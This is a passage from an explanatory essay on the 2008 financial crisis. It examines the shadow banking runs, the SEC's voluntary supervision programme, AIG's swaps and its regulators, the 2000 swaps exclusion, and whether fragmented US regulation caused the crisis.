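| Securities that the funds and securities lenders owned directly | $745 billion | $175 billion | $570 billion |
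| Repo from the same lenders | $196 billion | $14 billion | $182 billion |

Repo on these securities almost vanished, so there was a run, but it accounted for only about 13 percent of the $1.4 trillion contraction. The run on commercial paper came first, in the summer of 2007, while repo kept growing until the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. Average haircuts on private collateral in the money market funds' own repo loans rose only from 3 or 4 percent to between 5 and 7 percent, far below the 50 percent in Gorton and Metrick's index.

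Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Suppose a money market fund lends $1 to a dealer, which lends it to another dealer, which lends it to a hedge fund. That makes $3 of repo but only $1 of outside money. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count the $1 because they want to know how much funding the system lost. Gorton and Metrick defend counting every loan because a dealer facing a run cannot instantly get its cash back from the hedge fund. They also looked at loans between dealers, where haircuts may have risen much more. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had no data on the amount of that lending and knew of no regulator that did. The Office of Financial Research has since begun to collect some.

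The two studies are more compatible than their summaries suggest. Commercial paper accounts for more of the total loss of funding, while repo helps explain which firms nearly failed. Before Bear Stearns collapsed, private securities made up almost half the collateral in money market funds' repo loans to Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, but almost none at Barclays. The dealers that relied most on such collateral later borrowed most heavily from the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes. Heavy use of risky collateral may also have been a sign of weakness that had other causes.

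Commercial banks backed most of the commercial paper. When conduits could no longer sell it, doubtful loans came back to the banks and used up their capital. The largest measured part of the run therefore hit firms that already had full-time federal examiners.

### The Reserve Primary Fund

Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund with more than $60 billion, held $785 million of Lehman's debt, a little over 1 percent of its assets. The debt had been rated highly enough to satisfy the SEC's rules.

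A loss that small can start a run when a fund promises $1 a share. Imagine a fund with 100 shares and $99 of assets. If the owners of 50 shares withdraw $1 each, $49 remains for the other 50 shares, which are then worth 98 cents each. Investors therefore have a reason to withdraw first, as depositors do at a bank. The Reserve fund had no capital to absorb the loss, and the SEC had never required any.

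Investors asked to withdraw about $40 billion from the Reserve Primary Fund in two days. On September 16, 2008, the fund wrote its Lehman debt down to zero and announced that its shares were worth 97 cents. Investors in other money market funds couldn't be sure what their funds owned, and many moved their money into funds that held only government debt. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that taxable government funds took in $489 billion between September and December, while other taxable funds lost $234 billion. Companies that relied on those other funds to buy their commercial paper, including some with no connection to housing, suddenly had trouble borrowing.

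On September 19 the Treasury offered to guarantee money market fund shares that investors already held, in return for a fee from each fund. It backed the guarantee with the $50 billion Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress had created in the 1930s to steady the dollar. The Federal Reserve also lent banks money to buy commercial paper from the funds. The withdrawals slowed, and the Treasury never had to pay a claim. Reserve Primary's investors recovered about 99 cents on the dollar, though many waited months or years for the full amount.

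The SEC regulated money market funds but could neither insure their shares nor lend to them. The government stopped the run by giving the funds much the same protection that banks have for a year, although the funds had paid nothing for it in advance.

### The SEC's voluntary programme

The SEC was supposed to supervise Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. In 2004 it created the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme, which let it oversee a whole investment banking group instead of only the brokerage unit. Under the programme, the SEC directly supervised five groups: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. Together they had more than $4 trillion of assets at the end of 2007.

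The firms had reasons to volunteer for the programme. The European Union had threatened to restrict American firms that lacked a supervisor for the whole group, and joining also let the firms' brokers use their own mathematical models to calculate capital. In return, each parent company agreed to inspections, regular reports and minimum levels of capital and liquid assets.

About 13 SEC staff monitored the firms, in teams of three, and another seven inspected them, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). The SEC approved four of the five firms before it finished inspecting them. Its staff knew that Bear Stearns had exceeded its own internal limits on mortgage securities and that its risk managers were short of staff and expertise, but did not make it cut back. They acted as though they had no mandate to demand more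 capital while Bear Stearns passed the programme's test.

Bear Stearns passed the capital test even in the week it collapsed. The test compared capital with assets weighted by risk, and the minimum was 10 percent. A firm might have $3 of capital and $100 of highly rated securities that counted as only $20. Its ratio would be 15 percent, yet a 3 percent fall in the value of the securities would wipe out its capital. Bear Stearns's assets were about 33 times its capital.

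The programme's liquidity test required a firm to survive a year without unsecured loans, but it wrongly assumed that lenders would still accept good collateral. Bear Stearns had as much as $21 billion of liquid assets in early March 2008, up from $7.6 billion the previous May. During the week of March 10, its lenders refused to renew even secured loans. The New York Fed provided emergency money through JPMorgan Chase on March 14, and two days later JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns. Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC division in charge, later testified that supervisors had not expected a run on a well-capitalized securities firm with good assets, as ThinkAdvisor (2009) reported.

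By the end of September 2008 the programme effectively had no firms left to supervise. Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had arranged to become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. SEC chairman Christopher Cox closed the programme on September 26, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work", according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*.

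Cox's explanation is only partly convincing. A firm that can leave a programme has some power over its supervisor, but the SEC Office of Inspector General describes staff who seldom tested the limits of their authority. The office also did not claim to show that weak supervision caused Bear Stearns's collapse. Better supervisors might have demanded more capital years earlier, but once the run started, only the Federal Reserve could lend enough to make a difference.

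### Did the 2004 rule cause the leverage?

Many people blame the rule that created the programme. They say the SEC had limited brokers' debt to 15 times their capital, removed the limit in 2004, and then let the investment banks borrow more than 30 times theirs. Lee Pickard, a former head of the same SEC division, argued in 2008 that inadequate capital and the lack of limits on debt had caused the losses. Naked Capitalism's *Debunking the Myth That an SEC Capital Rule Change Helped Cause the Crisis* (2012) lists the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Alan Blinder among those who repeated the claim about the rule.

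The two numbers measure different things. The old limit applied to the ratio of a brokerage unit's debt to its net capital, which excludes assets that are hard to sell. The figure of 33 for Bear Stearns was the ratio of the entire group's assets to its capital. Brokers could instead choose a test that required net capital of at least 2 percent of what their customers owed them, and the large firms had used that test for years. The Baseline Scenario's *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (2012) reports that the economist Andrew Lo, drawing on a speech by Sirri, concluded that the 2004 change did not alter the restrictions on leverage.

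The firms' earlier leverage also counts against the popular account. Their leverage rose between 2004 and 2007, but Naked Capitalism points out that it had been just as high in 1997 and 1998, well before the rule.

Critics of the SEC have a better argument about the models. The law professor John Coffee told the Senate Banking Committee (2009) that the agency had in effect abandoned its capital rule and let the firms judge their own risks. The SEC expected the models to reduce capital charges, and GAO's 2004 summary of the rule records the SEC's estimate that firms could move the freed capital into business earning about 0.2 percentage points more. So the rule probably allowed some extra risk-taking, although how much is unclear. But it did not remove a limit that had been holding down the five groups' leverage. The SEC's larger mistake was to set no limit on each firm's total borrowing,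 even though it could now see the whole firm for the first time.

### Private credit in 2025 and 2026

Pozsar and colleagues predicted that tougher capital rules for banks after the crisis would make lending outside banks more profitable. Partly for that reason, private credit has grown since then. These are loans that investment funds make directly to companies, often midsize firms that might once have borrowed from a bank. Most estimates put the worldwide total near $2 trillion in 2025.

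These funds are generally harder to run on than the shadow banks of 2007. Pension funds and insurers usually commit their money for years, so they can't demand it back overnight. Many of the funds also borrow far less. A business development company, a type of US fund that lends to smaller firms and often sells shares to the public, may borrow up to about $2 for every $1 of its own capital, while Bear Stearns owed about $32. Money market funds have also changed. Most of the more than $7 trillion they held in 2025 was in government debt or in repo backed by it.

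American banks still lend to shadow banks, and their loans to nonbank financial firms of all kinds passed $1 trillion in 2025. That September the car lender Tricolor and the car-parts maker First Brands went bankrupt, and creditors alleged that each had pledged the same assets to more than one lender. Banks and private funds lost money, including $170 million at JPMorgan on Tricolor. Neither failure started a run, but they showed that lenders could miss basic facts about their collateral.

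Private credit funds for individual investors are more exposed to withdrawals. Many let investors take money out every quarter, usually up to a total of 5 percent of the fund, even though their loans last for years. In February 2026 the fund manager Blue Owl ended regular quarterly withdrawals from one such fund and sold $1.4 billion of loans from three funds. A limit on withdrawals slows a run and prevents some forced sales, but investors who expect a fund to impose one still have a reason to ask for their money early.

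Oversight of private credit remains divided among regulators. The SEC regulates the funds' managers and what they tell investors, bank supervisors examine the banks that lend to the funds, and state insurance departments oversee the insurers that buy many of the loans. Unlike banks, most private credit funds still have no supervisor that sets their capital requirements.

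## AIG and the supervisors who each saw part of it

American International Group (AIG) was the world's largest insurer and had far more supervisors than any of the shadow banks. In 2007 it had about $1 trillion of assets and customers in more than 130 countries. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner testified that its supervisors included insurance regulators in 20 states, more than 130 foreign governments and a federal agency, and that none had been "adequately aware" of what was going on at AIG (House Oversight Committee, 2012). The company needed an $85 billion government loan in September 2008, largely because of a unit that brought in about 7 percent of its income in 2006.

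### The group in 2007

State regulators supervised AIG's American insurers, which were legally based in 14 states and Puerto Rico, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010). Texas led on life insurance and Pennsylvania on property insurance, while New York and Delaware led on smaller lines. A lead state could only coordinate the others, and all the state regulators looked at the parent company only as it affected the insurers.

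AIG also owned a savings bank, or thrift. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a small Treasury agency, supervised any company that owned one, unless another federal supervisor already did. AIG's thrift had about $1.1 billion of assets, roughly a thousandth of the group's total, but owning it put the whole group under OTS supervision.

| Part of AIG | Supervisor | Main limit on oversight |
|---|---|---|
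| Insurers | States and foreign governments | Each saw mainly the companies in its own territory |
| Savings bank | OTS | Few, but the bank was tiny |
| AIG Financial Products, which dealt in swaps | OTS, through the parent; European regulators for some business of its French bank | No agency regulated most of its swaps |
| Parent company, which guaranteed Financial Products' debts | OTS | Powers designed to protect the savings bank; no capital requirement |

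AIG had some choice of supervisor. A former Senate lawyer told ProPublica that a 1999 law set off a "stampede" of financial firms seeking thrift charters so that the OTS would supervise them. The European Union also required AIG to have a supervisor for the whole group, the same demand that had pushed the investment banks towards the SEC, and the OTS lobbied European officials to accept it in that role.

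### What the swaps promised

AIG Financial Products ran much of its business from London. Its products included credit default swaps on the mortgage-backed CDOs described earlier. The buyer of such a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer for the loss if the CDO defaults. AIG covered only the safest layer, which would lose money only after the top-rated layer beneath it had taken losses.

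Suppose a bank owns $1 billion of that layer and pays AIG $1.2 million a year for protection. AIG expects never to pay a claim, and no regulator makes it set money aside to cover one. But under the contract, the bank can demand collateral from AIG if the CDO's market value falls by more than a set threshold, and that threshold shrinks if AIG's credit rating falls.

If the threshold is 5 percent and the CDO drops to 80 cents on the dollar, the bank can demand $150 million in cash, which is the $200 million fall in value less $50 million. If a rating agency then downgrades AIG and the threshold drops to zero, AIG must immediately post another $50 million, even though the CDO's price hasn't moved and nobody has defaulted. On $70 billion of similar swaps, the downgrade alone would require AIG to post another $3.5 billion.

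AIG's credit default swaps covered $527 billion of debt at their peak in 2007. AIG sold most of them to banks, largely European, that wanted to reduce their capital requirements, and these swaps caused very little of the loss. The swaps that caused most of it were on CDOs. They covered $72 billion at the end of September 2008, including $55 billion on CDOs with some exposure to subprime mortgages. The losses came mainly from 125 of Financial Products' roughly 44,000 contracts.

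Financial Products decided in December 2005 to stop selling protection on subprime CDOs because it thought lending standards had slipped, but it made no serious effort to hedge the swaps it had already sold. Some CDO managers could also replace old mortgage securities with newer ones, so the decision didn't fully protect AIG from the worst loans of 2006 and 2007.

Goldman Sachs made the first demand for collateral in July 2007. By September 12, 2008, buyers were asking for about $23 billion and AIG had paid about $19 billion, according to *September 2008*, the chapter on AIG by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. Three days later, the main rating agencies downgraded AIG, and the demands rose to about $32 billion. AIG had plenty of assets, but most of the cash was in its insurers, and state regulators would not let it move freely to the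 parent. That protected policyholders but left the parent with very little to pay the banks.

### The life insurers' losses

AIG was also losing money through securities lending. Its life insurers lent bonds to banks and other traders, who handed over cash as collateral and could ask for it back every two weeks or so. Lenders usually put this cash in safe investments such as Treasury bills, but AIG put much of it into mortgage securities that might take years to repay.

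AIG's state-regulated insurers ran a shadow banking programme, lending out bonds for cash and using the cash to buy mortgage securities. If an insurer lent a $100 bond against $100 in cash and bought a mortgage security that fell to $60, it would be $40 short when the borrower returned the bond and wanted the cash back. By the end of September 2008, roughly $40 billion of mortgage securities in the programme were worth $23.5 billion.

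State regulators knew about the programme and had approved its investment agreements, according to *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010). Finn was an OTS regional director and had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. The Commission reports that the states had been working with AIG to reduce its exposure to mortgages, but most of the money was still invested in them when borrowers began to leave the programme. New York's insurance superintendent, Eric Dinallo, argued that AIG's disputes with swap buyers made the borrowers leave faster. A lawyer for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called the two problems a "double death spiral".

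Finn also testified that AIG had run short of cash rather than capital. The economists Robert McDonald and Anna Paulson disagree in *AIG in Hindsight* (2015). They put AIG's losses at $21 billion or more on securities lending and over $30 billion on the swaps, and found that the lending losses threatened the solvency of the life insurers. They also found that some of the underlying securities later suffered real write-downs, so AIG could not have recovered everything by waiting for the panic to pass. The lending losses are evidence against blaming AIG's collapse entirely on the lack of a regulator, since the states had clear legal power over the insurers that made them.

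### Brooksley Born's questions

In 1993 the CFTC exempted privately negotiated swaps between large institutions from most of its rules, though it could still pursue fraud and manipulation. The market then grew quickly, and in May 1998 the agency, chaired by Brooksley Born, asked whether the exemption still made sense. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) reported $28.7 trillion of interest-rate and currency contracts, measured by the amounts used to calculate payments. The contracts' market value was about 3 percent of that.

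In the release, the agency asked whether dealers should have to register, hold capital and report their trades. It also raised the possibility of using clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and collect collateral from both. The release changed no rules, and the agency wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind".

On the same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt announced their "grave concerns" in a statement from the Treasury's Office of Public Affairs (1998). They questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction and said they were prepared to seek legislation. They worried that the CFTC's questions would cast doubt on existing contracts.

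This argument had some merit. Futures traded off an exchange were generally illegal, so if a court decided that a swap was really a future, the party losing money on it might refuse to pay. The 1993 exemption removed most of that risk, but the CFTC had no power to waive the Shad-Johnson accord's ban on single-stock futures, so swaps on shares remained in legal doubt. Still, the release left every exemption in force, and Congress could have fixed the legal problem without giving up on capital and reporting rules.

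Bills to restrain the CFTC followed within weeks. In July, Brooksley Born warned a House committee that one of them would stop the agency from acting in a market emergency (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998). Six days later, she told the Senate she had a similar objection to the Treasury's draft. The Securities Industry Association, the brokers' trade body, also opposed the agency in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998).

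In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had huge swap positions, nearly collapsed, and the New York Fed had to bring its lenders together to rescue the fund. This looked like good evidence for Born's concerns. But the following month Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from writing new swap rules, and Born left in 1999. POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes records that show how hard senior members of the administration had worked against the CFTC's effort. The President's Working Group, the committee set up after the 1987 crash, then recommended excluding most swaps between large institutions from the law the CFTC enforces. According to a U.S. Senate hearing record, the group's findings were unanimous, so by then the CFTC had agreed too.

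### The 2000 exclusion and New York's reply

Congress largely followed that advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000. The act took most swaps between large institutions away from the CFTC. It also barred the SEC from regulating swaps based on securities, except to pursue fraud, manipulation and insider trading. Under the act, no federal agency could require collateral or trade reports for those swaps as a product.

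The act also overrode state gambling laws. Many states had banned "bucket shops", where customers bet on share prices without anyone buying a share. A cash-settled swap can look much the same to a court. Congress did not want losing parties to escape their debts by calling the contract an illegal bet.

Insurance law was another possible way to regulate credit default swaps. New York's insurance department had concluded in 2000 that a swap was not insurance if it paid out whether or not the buyer had lost anything. On September 22, 2008, six days after the AIG rescue, the state announced that from January it would treat swaps as insurance if the buyer owned the underlying debt, and would require their sellers to have an insurance licence. New York suspended the plan in November, when federal agencies set out their own proposals for the market.

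The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed the federal deregulation for stopping states from regulating AIG's swaps as insurance. New York's announcement makes this doubtful, because the state evidently believed in 2008 that existing law gave it power over some of these swaps.

The Commission also argued that insurance rules would have forced AIG to hold reserves and kept it out of contracts that required collateral. The collateral argument is stronger. MBIA and Ambac, two state-regulated insurers that specialized in guaranteeing bonds, held reserves but still misjudged the similar CDOs they guaranteed and lost billions of dollars. Because they generally had not promised to post collateral, they declined over months instead of running out of cash in a week.

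### What the OTS could have done

Finn defended the OTS by arguing that Congress had given it power over parent companies to protect savings banks. AIG's savings bank had no dealings with Financial Products, and European recognition gave the agency no new authority under American law. John Reich, a former OTS director, told the Commission that Financial Products had slipped through a regulatory gap, and that the OTS supervising AIG was "like a gnat on an elephant".

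But the OTS could and did examine the parent's subsidiaries. Finn described several reviews of Financial Products from 2004 onwards. In March 2006 the OTS reported weaknesses in the unit's stress testing and credit risk management to AIG's board, and in early 2007 it recommended another look at the unit's models. In March 2008 it downgraded its rating of the group and warned in a letter that AIG's oversight of the unit lacked "independence, transparency, and granularity", as quoted in Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008).

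None of this made AIG hedge the swaps or set aside enough cash. The OTS only made recommendations about the unit, which had $100 billion of assets, but it issued orders where it felt more confident. In June 2007 it took formal action against AIG's savings bank over the bank's treatment of mortgage borrowers and made AIG reserve $128 million to fix the problems.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) failed to look closely at AIG's swaps. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the OTS made a limited review in July 2007, a week before Goldman's first demand for collateral, and judged the risk too small to measure. It began a thorough review only in September 2008, ten days before AIG went to the Federal Reserve for help. AIG had already published the size of its swap portfolio in its annual reports, and in February 2008 it had reported billions of dollars in losses. Because this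 information was public, limited legal powers cannot explain why the OTS waited. Scott Polakoff, its acting director, later accepted some responsibility before a Senate committee, according to Consumer Watchdog's *OTS admits fault in AIG oversight*.

The Congressional Oversight Panel wrote that the OTS had "the power and the duty" to make AIG cut its risks, but also that the swaps were outside the agency's authority. It based the second statement on a conversation with the OTS. The two statements are easier to reconcile if one separates the swaps from the company that guaranteed them. Nobody could set rules for the swaps, but the OTS supervised the company.

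It is less certain how much the OTS could have forced that company to do. Finn asked Congress to give group supervisors the power to set capital requirements for unregulated subsidiaries, which suggests that the OTS doubted it had this power. A determined supervisor could still have found the problem years earlier and pressed AIG's board to deal with it. The panel thought even a better regulatory structure would probably not have prevented the build-up of risk, since AIG's own managers did not understand the risk.

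Peter Wallison, who dissented from the Commission's report, put more of the blame on AIG itself. ThinkAdvisor (2011) quotes him calling the company an "outlier", the only one known to have failed because of its credit default swaps. Other dealers worked under the same 2000 law, and many bought protection to offset what they sold. The law made it possible for AIG to sell protection without offsetting it, but doesn't explain why AIG chose to do so or why the OTS noticed so late.

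### The rescue and the 2010 law

On September 16, 2008, the New York Fed agreed to lend AIG $85 billion, and the government took a stake of about 80 percent. Total support eventually reached $182 billion. The panel criticized officials for paying AIG's swap buyers in full without making a loan conditional on the buyers accepting discounts. In 2010 the Congressional Budget Office expected taxpayers to lose $36 billion, but the government had made about $22.7 billion by the time it sold its last shares in December 2012.

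The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 repealed the swaps exclusion. Dealers now have to register and meet capital and collateral rules, and many standard swaps must go through clearing houses. The act also abolished the OTS and gave the Federal Reserve supervision of the companies that own savings banks. The Federal Reserve supervised AIG from 2013 to 2017, after FSOC, the new council of regulators, designated it as a risk to the financial system.

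Congress kept the old division between the agencies, however, as the 2010 predecessor of Labonte's guide shows. It gave the CFTC authority over swaps on interest rates, currencies, commodities and broad indexes, and the SEC authority over "security-based swaps", which depend on a single company's shares or debt, a single security or a narrow index. Both agencies regulate contracts that mix the two. A firm like AIG Financial Products would need to register with the SEC for its swaps on individual CDOs and with the CFTC for its interest-rate swaps.

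The Dodd-Frank Act forbids states to regulate swaps as insurance. Swap dealers began registering with the CFTC at the end of 2012, but the SEC did not require dealers in security-based swaps to register until late 2021. That category would have included the contracts that sank AIG.

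## Whether fragmentation caused the 2008 crisis

The OTS had the authority to examine AIG's parent company but missed the danger in AIG's swaps, so the lack of a regulator doesn't fully explain AIG's trouble. Many accounts still blame the 2008 crisis on how the United States divides regulation among agencies. That claim is hard to judge because people mean different things by it, and good evidence for one meaning may be irrelevant to another.

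### Three versions of the claim

Some people who blame fragmentation for the crisis mean that nobody had the legal power to stop what was happening. If they are right, we should find that the loans and firms that did the most damage were outside every regulator's authority, and that some officials wanted to act but couldn't.

Others who blame fragmentation mean that firms chose weak regulators, and that regulators went easy on firms to attract or keep them. A list of banks that switched regulators isn't enough to show this, because a reckless bank might look for a lenient regulator and then fail because it was reckless. There must also be evidence that the two regulators would have treated the same bank differently, and that the switch came early enough to matter.

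Another version of the argument that fragmentation caused the crisis is that each agency saw only its own part of the system and nobody put the parts together. Supporting this claim requires evidence that the agencies' combined information would have revealed the danger and, though people often forget this, some reason to think that officials would have acted on it.

### Powers that nobody used

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission said deregulation had opened gaps in the oversight of shadow banking and swaps, but rejected the view that regulators had been powerless. It wrote that they "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". Its examples included the SEC, which could have required the investment banks to hold more capital, and the New York Fed, which could have restrained Citigroup.

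Its main example was mortgages. A 1994 law let the Federal Reserve ban unfair or deceptive mortgage practices by any lender, including companies that no bank supervisor examined. The Federal Reserve did not issue broad rules under it until July 2008, when most of the bad loans were years old.

Mortgage lending had real gaps too. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports, in its chapter on the last years of the boom, that the Treasury's financial crimes unit found that brokers with no federal standards or oversight had arranged two-thirds of the loans being made. Lenders without insured deposits did not have to report suspected fraud to the government. The Federal Reserve could write rules for independent mortgage companies but did not send examiners to check that they complied.

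Still, a broker in Florida needed somebody to fund the loan, and the money usually came through a bank or investment bank that had a federal supervisor. Most of the securities made from the loans also went through the SEC. For the highest-rated ones, issuers filed a general document in advance and then a supplement for each deal, which gave investors the details of the actual loans. An SEC official told the Commission that the staff did not review the supplements.

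Peter Wallison, the Commission member who called AIG an outlier, notes in *Dissenting Statement* (2011) that many banks and savings associations failed in the crisis even though Congress had greatly tightened bank regulation in 1991. He argues that investment banks might well have got into trouble even if they had come under the same rules.

The claim that regulators lacked the necessary powers holds for most swaps and for the capital of money market funds, but not for the mortgages themselves. Without those mortgages, investors would have had much less reason to run.

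### Countrywide changes its regulator

In November 2006 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, announced that it wanted to turn its national bank into a savings bank. The change would put the bank and its parent company under the OTS instead of the OCC and the Federal Reserve. Countrywide said it wanted to work with one regulator instead of two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006).

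Countrywide's managers gave other reasons in private. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission obtained a briefing paper from that July that described OTS regulation of parent companies as "not as intrusive as that of the Federal Reserve" and the OTS as less sophisticated. In August the chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, told colleagues that the Federal Reserve seemed troubled by "pay options" and the OTS did not.

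Pay options are mortgages that let the borrower pay less than the interest due. On a $300,000 loan at 7 percent, the interest is $1,750 a month. A borrower who pays only $1,000 a month adds the other $750 to the debt, which grows by more than $9,000 in a year. The borrower still gains equity if the house gains value faster than that. Mozilo worried that these loans brought in a large part of the company's business and profit.

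The OTS had a financial incentive to attract Countrywide, because most of its funding came from fees paid by the firms it supervised. It had also been running an "outreach effort" since 2005 to promote its charter. Alan Greenspan had defended this kind of competition between regulators in the 1990s, when he was chairman of the Federal Reserve. He told Congress that the threat of losing banks kept any one regulator from becoming arbitrary or rigid, as quoted in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Deregulation Redux*. Countrywide's emails show that the same threat put pressure on a regulator that was worried about bad loans.

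Countrywide's switch of regulators is a very clear case of regulatory arbitrage, but it came very late. According to the OCC, the switch took effect on March 12, 2007, when subprime lenders were already going bankrupt. By then Countrywide had made most of its worst loans, under the supervision of the Federal Reserve and the OCC. Bank of America bought the company in July 2008. The switch may have let Countrywide keep making loans that the Federal Reserve disliked for a little longer, but it cannot explain the loans of 2005 and 2006.

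The OTS's record with firms it had supervised for years is more damaging. UPI (2008) reported that by November 2008 the government had seized three of the largest lenders the OTS supervised, IndyMac, Washington Mutual and Downey. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulator takes heat over IndyMac*, the OTS still gave IndyMac the second-best of five ratings in January 2008. IndyMac failed that July.

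Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual, a bank with about $300 billion of assets, and its subprime lender, Long Beach, between 2004 and 2008, according to the Senate investigators' report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. But they didn't force the bank to fix them. An OTS email from September 2005, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, says it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" lenders that had not yet lost much money.

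Banks also switched from federal to state charters. The Washington Post counted at least 30 that escaped federal action this way, according to CJR's *Solid Post Reporting on Regulation* (2009). One was a Pennsylvania bank that regulators had ordered to limit its dealings with companies its own directors owned. Thirty is a small share of several thousand banks, but the count excludes any bank whose supervisor backed down because the bank might leave.

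### The same bank under two examiners

None of this proves that the regulators would have treated the same bank differently, because bad lenders may have chosen the OTS as their regulator. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Inconsistent Regulators* by studying state-chartered banks, which can't choose who examines them in a given year.

State and federal examiners take turns examining these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, under a policy that began with a 1994 law. Each examination ends in a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5, named after the six things it covers: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

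Suppose a bank gets a 2 from its state in 2003, a worse rating of 3 from the FDIC in 2004, a 2 from the state in 2005 and another 3 from the FDIC in 2006. One bank's health might have changed that way, but thousands of banks would not weaken whenever a federal examiner was due and recover in time for the state's exam. If the pattern holds on average, the examiners must be causing it.

Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by upgrading more often. The gap was widest for the rating of management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital and lower profits under federal examiners, which suggests that those examiners made banks admit losses and build up capital. The main results cover 1996 to 2010 and banks with less than $10 billion in assets, according to American Banker's *Are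 State Regulators Too Lax?*.

Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment was the most important factor in why state regulators were softer. State officials apparently did not want to restrict lending when people nearby were losing their jobs. Some state agencies were also short of money and trained staff. The researchers found no sign that examiners were going easy on banks in the hope of working for them later.

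States undo federal downgrades, and the gap between the two regulators widens in bad times, when banks most need a thorough examination. Neither would be expected if they were simply dividing the labour, with the state doing a routine check-up and the federal agency a thorough one. The policy of taking turns itself made supervision softer. Before it began, these banks faced both regulators in every cycle and were treated more strictly. This supports having overlapping regulators, provided both examine each bank in every cycle.

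The evidence that leniency caused bank failures is weaker. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay federal rescue money. But a bad local economy could make examiners lenient and also cause banks to fail, so leniency may not be the cause. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in their 2013 draft that inconsistent regulation "adversely impacts" how well the rules work, but in the journal version (2014) they wrote only that it "may" do so.

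The rotation did not apply to national banks, savings banks under the OTS or investment banks, so the comparison excludes nearly all the firms at the centre of the 2008 crisis. It does show that the choice of regulator can matter even when the rules are identical, which the charter-shopping argument depends on.

### What each regulator could see

John Snow, Treasury secretary from 2003 to 2006, called the regulators together to ask about poor mortgage lending. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that their basic response was that there might be a problem, "but it's not in my field of view". Each regulator pointed out that its own institutions had plenty of capital and few defaults. An FBI official who was trying to get more resources for mortgage fraud said he'd had no contact with the banking regulators.

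Congress had partly designed supervision to be divided among agencies. A 1999 law made the Federal Reserve responsible for large financial groups as a whole but told it to rely as far as possible on other agencies' examinations of the parts. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman during the crisis, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that this made it hard for any one regulator to see all the risks in a large banking group. Regulators missed dangerous positions in the nonbank subsidiaries of Citigroup and Wachovia.

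All this supports the version about information, but the regulators did pool their information at least once. In 2005, examiners from the Federal Reserve and other agencies studied six companies that together made almost half the country's mortgages, including Countrywide and Washington Mutual. They found that very risky loans were growing fast and that lending standards had slipped. This gave regulators the system-wide view that Snow had found missing, at least a year before the subprime market collapsed.

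The agencies responded with guidance, which banks had no legal duty to follow. They published a draft in late 2005 and the final text in 2006. Bankers and members of Congress objected, and opposition from the OTS helped delay the guidance for almost a year. Susan Bies, then a Federal Reserve governor, recalled a further concern that stricter treatment of banks would send business to mortgage lenders the Federal Reserve did not supervise.

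Bies's concern shows how divided oversight can discourage a regulator from acting even when it has the facts and the power to do so. A supervisor that expects risky loans to move to lenders it doesn't supervise gains little by stopping them at its own banks, and it receives all the complaints. It is hard to say how much this mattered in 2005, because some officials also thought guidance was enough and others worried about holding back innovation.

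Regulators sometimes had the facts but misread them. Before the crisis, they recognized that CDOs and credit default swaps could concentrate risk. But they left mortgage securities and CDOs out of their warning to banks about complex products because they thought those risks were straightforward and well understood, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness*. Merging the agencies would not have corrected that mistake.

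### Britain and Canada

The Commission's four Republican members all dissented from its report. Three of them, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), argued in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* that the majority had focused too much on US regulation. Britain, Spain, Ireland, France and Australia also had housing bubbles, and large financial firms failed in Britain, Germany, Spain and Iceland under quite different regulators, many of them stricter. Causes peculiar to the United States cannot easily explain these cases. The three put more weight on cheap money from abroad, too much borrowing and large bets on housing by firms of every kind.

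Wallison, the fourth dissenter, thought that the crisis would never have happened without US housing policy, which he blamed for 27 million risky mortgages. That figure uses a much broader definition of a risky loan than most others do. The objection that other countries also had housing bubbles counts at least as strongly against his theory as against the majority's. He replied that those bubbles had caused only small mortgage losses when they burst.

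Britain is the most useful comparison because it had the kind of single regulator that American reformers often ask for. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised banks, insurers and securities firms. Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, got less than a quarter of its funding from ordinary depositors and most of the rest from financial markets. When those markets froze in August 2007, the bank could not replace the money. In September savers queued outside its branches in Britain's first major bank run since the nineteenth century, and the government nationalized it in February 2008.

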